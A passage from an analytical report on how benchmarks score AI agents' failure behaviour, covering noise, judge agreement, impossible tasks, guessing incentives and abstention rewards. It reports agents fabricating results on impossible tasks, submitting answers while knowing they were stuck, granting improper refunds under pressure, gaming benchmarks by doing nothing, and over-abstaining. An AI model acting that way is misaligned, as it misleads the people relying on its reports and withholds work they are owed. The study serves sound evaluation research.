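|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, discrimination | Lower stated confidence in failures than in successes | Pairs of one success and one failure |
| AA-Omniscience | Not giving a wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly |
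| MIRAGE | Choosing an accepted alternative verdict | All cases |
| Tallam | Not presenting an incomplete answer as complete | Tasks with important evidence hidden |
| Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | Stopping before a hazardous action | Scenarios where something is missing |

Some of the measures, such as calibration, partly depend on accuracy, and MIRAGE's decision accuracy combines accuracy with failure behaviour. The experiment with 144 scenarios doesn't test whether an agent can do difficult work, so it can't show whether the more accurate models stop at better moments. The studies also test mostly different models. For agents with tools, none of them counts correct results, graceful failures and silent failures separately on the same tasks. A firm would need those counts to compare real agents the way it compares N and S.

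The most likely explanation is that very weak models do badly on both accuracy and failure behaviour, so studies that include them find high correlations. Among strong models, failure behaviour seems to depend more on what the developer trained for and what the firm builds around the model. Gemini's wrong answers fell by almost half between two versions with the same accuracy, and adding one program to seven very different models brought their scores for blocking hazardous actions within four points of one another.

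Dawes argued that weights hardly matter, but he assumed that the measures weren't negatively correlated. That assumption may well hold across all the models on the market, but it may not hold among the best few, which are usually the only ones a buyer compares. In the rate version, with every wrong answer counted as a silent failure, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience if failure behaviour has less than about 35% of the weight, and loses at any higher weight.

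## Can failure behaviour be measured well enough to carry its weight?

AA-Omniscience now has 3,000 questions, enough to estimate a model's share of wrong answers to within about 1.5 percentage points. Agent benchmarks are much smaller: Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and the airline part of tau-bench has 50, and a good agent fails only some of them. Any measure of failure behaviour based on so few failures will be noisy, and giving it more weight makes the ranking noisier.

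### Ten failures out of 200

Suppose an agent gets 190 of 200 tasks right, and five of its ten failures are graceful. The standard error of a measured proportion estimates how far it typically lies from the figure that an endless supply of similar tasks would give. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, it is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*):

- Accuracy: √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 200), or about 0.015
- Graceful share of failures: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 0.16

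With equal weights, the overall score has a standard error of about 0.08, and the graceful share accounts for 99% of its sampling variance. The 95% interval is about ±3 points for accuracy alone and ±16 points for the overall score. The graceful share would therefore dominate the ranking even if every agent were equally good, because of sampling error rather than real differences between agents.

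The problem grows as agents improve, because there are fewer failures to measure. The table assumes 200 tasks, equal weights and an agent whose failures are graceful half the time.

| Accuracy | Failures | Standard error of accuracy | Of the graceful share | Of the overall score, share version | Of the overall score, rate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.023 |
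| 90% | 20 | 0.021 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.017 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| 98% | 4 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.008 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.007 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

When an agent is 95% accurate, the share of its failures that are graceful adds less noise to the score than accuracy does only if that share's weight is below about 9%. The designer would need about 21,000 tasks to measure the share as precisely as accuracy.

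The rate version does much better because it counts silent failures over all 200 tasks. Its small standard errors are a little misleading, though, because an agent with one silent failure and an agent with three differ by only one percentage point in the silent-failure-free rate, which is about the standard error of the difference. The test therefore can't show which of the two is better, and that would matter a great deal to a firm that loses $500 on each silent failure.

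The formula is also unreliable with so few cases. If all ten failures are graceful, it gives a standard error of zero, as though the agent could never fail silently. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues against such error bars, which assume many independent samples, and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones. The Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, puts the share of that agent's failures that are graceful between 72% and 100%.

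Even a precise graceful share wouldn't compare agents fairly, because each agent's share depends on which tasks it failed. An agent with 99% accuracy may have failed only the two hardest tasks, where its mistakes are also hardest to notice.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

A designer can avoid both problems by giving every agent the same impossible or underspecified tasks. With 200 such tasks, the standard error of the share that an agent ends gracefully is at most 0.035, regardless of its accuracy on ordinary work.

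Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, build such tasks automatically. They run agents built with three strong models on ordinary tasks and record which tools each successful run used. Tools that appear in every successful run count as critical, and removing them should make the task impossible. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 tasks in four benchmarks. People checked 283 of the 1,036 and confirmed that about 94% were impossible.

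Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models. GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the ordinary tasks but carried on with 54.6% of the impossible ones. If about 6% of the supposedly impossible tasks are in fact possible, even a perfect agent would carry on with some of them, but that can't explain differences this large. The instructions make stopping easier than it would be in ordinary use, because they tell each model to judge whether the task is feasible before it starts, and agents don't usually get that hint.

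A set of impossible tasks also needs feasible ones to show whether agents abstain too often. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the feasible original of each task they make impossible. Some impossible tasks lack a prerequisite, some have conflicting requirements, and others contain a trap that the agent discovers only while working. In one, the user asks for eleven lost records when only five ever existed.

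On 64 blocked terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 84.4% but met the full standard for stopping in only 40.6%. That standard also requires the agent not to fabricate a result, to abandon the task itself, and to give the right reason. The same runs could score 84 or 41, depending on what the designer counts as a graceful failure.

Chen and colleagues found a second problem for designers when they changed the software around the model to write the abandonment notice automatically. A simple check for the notice would have credited 53 of the 64 runs, although the agent had written none of the notices. They also searched for better software using only its performance on blocked tasks. The version they selected for retail tasks completed 9 of 32 new feasible tasks, compared with 19 for the original version, and did no better than the original on new blocked tasks. They ran each task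 only once, but a drop of ten tasks is large.

In the terminal tasks, Chen and colleagues know in advance what the obstacle is, so fixed rules can grade the runs without a judge. But impossible tasks test only one source of failure. N's ten silent mistakes might all be on refunds that were possible, where N misread an amount without noticing. An agent could be excellent at spotting missing tools and still make all ten of those mistakes.

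### Loud and quiet faults

Designers can get closer to such mistakes by making a tool return something wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, did this with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. In each faulty run, one tool call timed out, named a tool that no longer existed, failed because a parameter had been renamed, or returned a plausible but wrong value. The first three faults produce an explicit error message, while the fourth looks like a normal result. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, leaving out those in which the agent never triggered the fault.

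| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |
| A correct result | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |

The last row shows that agents reported problems in more than a quarter of trials where the call had succeeded. If they raised unrelated concerns at the same rate in the other trials, they noticed only (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the wrong values. A benchmark that rewards every reported problem without a fault-free comparison would reward many false alarms.

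Many trials don't necessarily provide much independent evidence. The 374 trials with a wrong value came from only 24 tasks, and their interval is as wide as one from about 57 independent trials. Adding new tasks therefore reduces the noise more than repeating the same ones many times.

Noticing a fault is only part of failing gracefully. Kraishan found that models that reason at length before acting noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. There was no clear difference in how often the two kinds recovered. A benchmark would therefore favour the ordinary models if it scored noticing and the reasoning models if it scored changes of action.

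### How far a judge agrees with a person

A program can compare two databases, but deciding whether an agent admitted a problem requires reading what it wrote. Researchers usually have a language model do this and check a sample of its labels against a person's.

The percentage of matching labels flatters the judge when one label is common. Suppose a clerk and a model read the same 100 failed runs, and each labels 80 as silent and 20 as graceful. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the runs. Kappa corrects for this:

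kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the clerk and the model agree on 84 runs, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kraishan first had a judge sort the agents' reactions into three categories: no reaction, acknowledging the problem, and noticing it but explaining it away. Kappa between the judge and one human coder was 0.47. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, the human labelled the reaction as acknowledging the problem and the judge labelled it as explaining the problem away. When the categories were reduced to whether or not the agent had treated the result as a problem, agreement rose to 85.9% across 92 trials and kappa rose to 0.69. Kraishan based no claims on the three categories.

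A designer might give full marks for acknowledging a problem, half marks for explaining it away and none for silence. Those 19 disagreements alone would then lower the average score on the 92 trials by about ten points, only because the judge was harsher than the human. But without that distinction, the two-way label groups an agent that notices an odd balance and then assures the customer that all is well with one that reports the problem, even though the first has come close to a silent failure.

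Labelling errors distort a score even when there are only two labels. Suppose a judge mislabels 14% of graceful failures as silent and 14% of silent ones as graceful, roughly the rate Kraishan's figures imply if the human was always right. N's graceful share then rises from 0 to 0.14 and S's falls from 0.90 to 0.79. At equal weights, S's lead in the share version shrinks from 40 points to 27. In the rate version, the same errors move each agent's score by only about one point, because they affect only the failed runs. More tasks would reduce the random noise but not this distortion.

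### Naming what went wrong

Agreement falls further when judges have to say why an agent failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two language models review 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The models' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 on whether the agent had really failed but 0.41 on why.

Two groups of people also reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed. Kappa was 0.59 between the two groups but only 0.19 to 0.32 between the groups and the models. Raw agreement between people and models was 76% to 82%, but most of the runs were genuine failures, so reviewers would often have agreed by chance. Kappa is probably higher on ordinary runs, since this sample deliberately included the difficult ones.

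The format of the question can matter as much as the judge. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) gave eight models 400 short, invented records of agents at work and asked what, if anything, had gone wrong in each. In one version, the models chose from a list of labels, such as "wrong tool" or "missed constraint". In the other, they described the problem in their own words, and a program matched the description to a label, with help from another model when the wording was unfamiliar. Without the list, agreement with the reference labels fell by 14.8 to 40.1 points.

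| Model | Agreement with the list | Agreement without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 94.3% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81.8% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 68.6% | 53.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini moved from seventh of the eight models to first, narrowly. The models were diagnosing records of other agents' work, so the result describes them as judges and can't show that agents do worse at their own tasks without a list. Some of the drop may come from the matching. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that it assigned 3% to 5% of the free answers to the wrong label, but no person has checked this. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the records and reference labels, and the two researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking.

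Scores fell much less on their simpler test, in which the models had to decide what an agent should do next, such as act, ask, refuse or stop. Removing the list lowered scores by an average of about 4 points for the four closed models and about 6 for the four open ones. This fits the other two studies, where judges were more reliable on a broad decision than on a detailed explanation.

### Failures that weren't failures

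A benchmark can score how an agent failed only if it has correctly recorded a failure. Dong and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures and concluded that 15.3% were recorded wrongly, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected the result, and in seven the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. Error rates seemed to vary by benchmark, from none of 24 failures in WorkArena to five of 23 in each of WebArena and AssistantBench. The audit didn't cover recorded successes, so it doesn't measure how often graders accept bad work.

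These errors distort a failure-behaviour score more than an accuracy score. When an agent completes a task and correctly reports success, but a faulty grader gives it a zero, the report is counted as a false claim. If this happened in one of the five silent failures in the 200-task example, correcting it would raise accuracy from 95% to 95.5% but the graceful share from 50% to 56%. As agents improve, real failures become rarer but the broken tasks remain, so a growing share of the failure behaviour that the benchmark records may come from its own errors.

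In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found an even larger problem in the airline tasks of tau-bench. They read the logs of 13 agents and judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five runs from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the team began its search with tasks that almost every agent failed.

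Some of the flawed tasks require the agent to cancel a booking that the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent that refuses and explains why has done the right thing, but the benchmark records a failure. A scheme that gives half marks for graceful failure would therefore give that agent only half marks for a correct result.

Deciding which tasks are flawed is a matter of judgement. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them (kappa 0.64). GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound (kappa 0.44). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a kappa of 0.60. Both models caught nearly all the flawed tasks, so they would be useful for choosing which tasks a person should check, but a designer who deleted everything they flagged would lose many good tasks.

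### What the logs add

Logs can also reveal serious differences between agents with similar outcome scores. In 13 of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. The researchers counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed about the same share of tasks in all five runs, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

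Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find these violations, and there were only 13 tasks, so the true ratio could be well above or below four. A gap that large would probably remain despite a fair amount of misgrading. Most gaps between neighbouring agents on a leaderboard are far smaller, and a failure-behaviour component with this much error could easily reverse them.

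## What do scoring rules teach agents to do?

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and they train models with rewards that work much like scores. A scoring rule that rewards guessing can therefore change an agent's behaviour as well as its ranking.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and it asks a model for a stranger's birthday. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so guessing has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best policy under such a rule, whatever the model believes about the answer.

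When models are scored only on accuracy, one that admits when it is unsure will rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declines to answer far more often and makes many fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

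Separate tests for made-up answers already exist, but the 2025 paper argues that they can't outweigh the main benchmarks. Of ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication. A developer who taught a model to abstain would raise its scores on one or two specialist tests and lower them on nearly all the others.

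The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only which behaviour raises a score, not whether accuracy benchmarks have led companies to build models that guess. That depends on how the companies train and select their models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and were well placed to know whether this happened, but a survey of scoring rules can't establish that it did.

### Stating the penalty

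Kalai and colleagues propose adding the confidence threshold and the penalty to each question's instructions, much as some school exams announce that wrong answers lose marks. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The best policy then depends on how sure the model is:

- If it is 60% sure, answering earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain.
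- If it is 75% sure, answering earns 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, the same as abstaining.
- If it is 80% sure, answering earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer.

The 2026 paper mostly words the same rule as 75% credit for abstaining and no credit for a mistake, which is easier to understand.

That paper also tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows the safeguard's effect on SimpleQA results when the instructions included nothing about scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

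| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

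This is weaker support for stating the penalty than it seems. At a penalty of 0, the researchers used a different safeguard, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. At a penalty of 1, the original safeguard raised every score even when the models didn't know about the penalty, so a hidden penalty would also have given developers a reason to adopt that safeguard.

Stating the rule changed how the models answered. Without the safeguard, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to make its best guess, so part of its low accuracy had come from caution. But the models didn't become cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, and they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

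Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated rules are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers. Their experiment covers only the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The 2025 paper also recommends stated thresholds for SWE-bench, where agents repair software over many steps, but we can't tell from SimpleQA results how well the thresholds would work there.

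### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Training experiments provide more direct evidence that a scoring rule can make a model guess. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on two rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, both receive −1 under the two-way reward, so training favours neither. Under the three-way reward, the abstention receives 0 and the average is −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If the group contains one abstention and one correct answer, the average under the three-way reward is +0.5, so the model becomes less likely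 to abstain.

The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. The rest are abstentions.

| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
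| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

After training on the two-way reward, the models abstained on at most 2% of questions, compared with 8% to 16% before. They gave more correct answers, but in three of the four rows they also gave more wrong ones. This closely fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, but this training rewarded accuracy alone, and commercial developers use other rewards as well.

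The three-way reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points compared with the two-way reward, but it also lowered the rate of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. If every wrong answer counts as a silent failure, the more cautious three-way model scores higher in all four comparisons under the rate version of the score when failure behaviour has more than about 23% of the weight.

On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, the main problem for Qwen with documents was telling which questions it could answer. After training, it abstained on about 83% of questions, and its correct answers fell from 11.5% to 8.4%. It answered another 9.0% wrongly, so it was right slightly less than half the time when it did answer. The three-way reward favours answering only above 50% confidence, so by that standard Qwen still answered a little too often, even though some of the lost accuracy looks like over-abstention.

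The reward can also make a model too cautious from the start. *KARL* (2026), which trained models on a similar three-way reward, describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores higher in these groups, so the model may settle on it before finding the correct answers it could give. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that group. Wei and colleagues' models evidently avoided this, so the risk probably depends on how often a model gets at least one answer in a group right early in training.

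### From wrong answers to unjustified actions

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian extend the argument to agents. They use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed without the information, evidence or permission that an action requires. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and two orders match. An agent that asks which order the customer means uses up a turn, and gets no credit for asking if the benchmark provides nobody to answer. If it simply picks one of the orders, it has a good chance of getting full marks.

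They trace compliance bias to training, benchmarks and the figures that companies use to judge their products. The support for each step varies a great deal:

| Step in the argument | Support | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings makes chat models agree with users, even wrongly | Published experiments on sycophancy | Evidence |
| The same training makes agents act without good grounds | An analogy between agreeable text and agreeable actions | Inference |
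| Agent benchmarks give no credit for a justified pause | The scoring rules of AgentBench, WebArena and GAIA | Evidence about the rules |
| Companies' product figures reward proceeding | Examples such as completion rate and number of turns, without data on their use | Mostly inference |
| Agents often proceed unsafely | Several tests and reviews of failures | Evidence |
| The incentives are what cause this | None of the cited tests varied the incentives | Inference |

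The rules of the three benchmarks support the third step. For example, AgentBench's database tasks compare only the final table with the expected one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checks it. The fifth step has decent support too. In ToolEmu, a simulated test with 144 cases and no malicious users, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

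However, agents might proceed unsafely because they don't notice that anything is missing, and changing the reward for pausing wouldn't necessarily fix that. In the 144-scenario experiment, two Claude models left most authorised tasks undone, and an incentive to proceed can't fully explain why agents stop too often. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Rabanser and colleagues for the claim that rule violations are among the most persistent problems, but Rabanser and colleagues' own results show that rule compliance improved noticeably.

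A penalty designed for question answering will often be too low for wrong actions, because an agent that guesses a record number may change the record before anyone can catch the mistake.

### Points for doing nothing

If designers reward agents for stopping, an agent may earn the reward without recognising any reason to stop. For example, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of tau-bench. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

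The benchmark includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent should look up the booking, see that the rules forbid the change and refuse, which leaves the database as it was. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without having to read the request or know the airline's rules.

Adding failure behaviour to the score would not have solved this problem. An empty response makes no false claim, so the idle agent avoids silent failure on 100% of tasks. With accuracy and failure behaviour weighted equally, it scores (0.38 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.69 in the rate version. The GPT-4o agent would score only 0.675 even if it never failed silently. The share version has an extra weakness, because an agent can raise its graceful share by handing over work it could have done.

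Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in how they judged the results. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without resolving any tasks.

Before testing real agents, a designer can easily find out what a benchmark awards for doing nothing by running an idle agent on it. The idle agent would also earn no credit for refusals if agents had to give the right reason for them, as Chen and colleagues require in their blocked tasks.

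### Scoring the questions an agent asks

HiL-Bench penalises agents both for guessing and for asking too many questions. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took software-repair and database-query tasks that strong models could usually solve, and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 of these gaps, called blockers. A database task might include the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

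The agent can put questions to a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one, the tool supplies the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Agents usually have to start work before they can see what is missing. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers in the database tasks when it had only the task description, and 61% when it could explore the database.

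The main score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

- Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- Recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of them has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four with five questions, it would have scored 80%. An agent that does nothing has a recall of zero, so it scores zero.

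The table compares pass rates when agents had all the information with pass rates when they had to ask for it. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
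| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

These drops are so large partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, so a guess that would often succeed in ordinary work almost never succeeds here. Newer models do better on the software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of them, though only 27% of the database tasks.

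The GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models asked few questions, while Gemini asked an average of 6.6 per database task, many of them irrelevant. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. That is close to the worst kind of silent failure, because the agent had the information it needed to fail gracefully.

Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, and this choice can affect the ranking, as can the weighting of accuracy against failure behaviour. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 34.6% of the blockers and GPT-5.3-Codex 23.5%. Claude also passed more tasks, but Codex has the higher Ask-F1 because a larger share of its questions were relevant. If answering a question takes a minute and a wrong assumption wastes an afternoon, a firm would reasonably prefer Claude.

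Every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers, so an agent that always expects something to be missing is never wrong about that. A firm would also need to know how often the agent asks when it already has everything it needs.

### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a tool-using agent built on the open model Qwen3 32B. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, it received a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. They used this reward instead of Ask-F1 because Ask-F1 gives too little feedback during a run.

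Under this reward, an agent can ask many needless questions and still gain points overall. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 plus a bonus of 0.25, while an irrelevant question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected score if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker, since 0.15 × 0.55 is roughly 0.85 × 0.1. Asking too many irrelevant questions still lowers the score. The agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers would lose 4.6 points for the irrelevant ones and earn only 2.0 for the others.

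The researchers trained agents on 120 tasks in each domain and tested them on 30 others. Precision, recall and the share of tasks passed all improved, although agents earned no reward for completing a task. An agent trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. With 30 test tasks per domain, each task changes the pass rate by more than three points, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

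The experiment shows that an agent with tools can learn to ask better questions when somebody is there to answer. The experiment's reward treats an agent that stops and reports a problem the same as one that submits a wrong result as finished. Wei and colleagues' three-way reward separates the two, but they tested it only on question answering, so their gains don't show that an agent would learn to pass a refund to a person when it was about to get it wrong.
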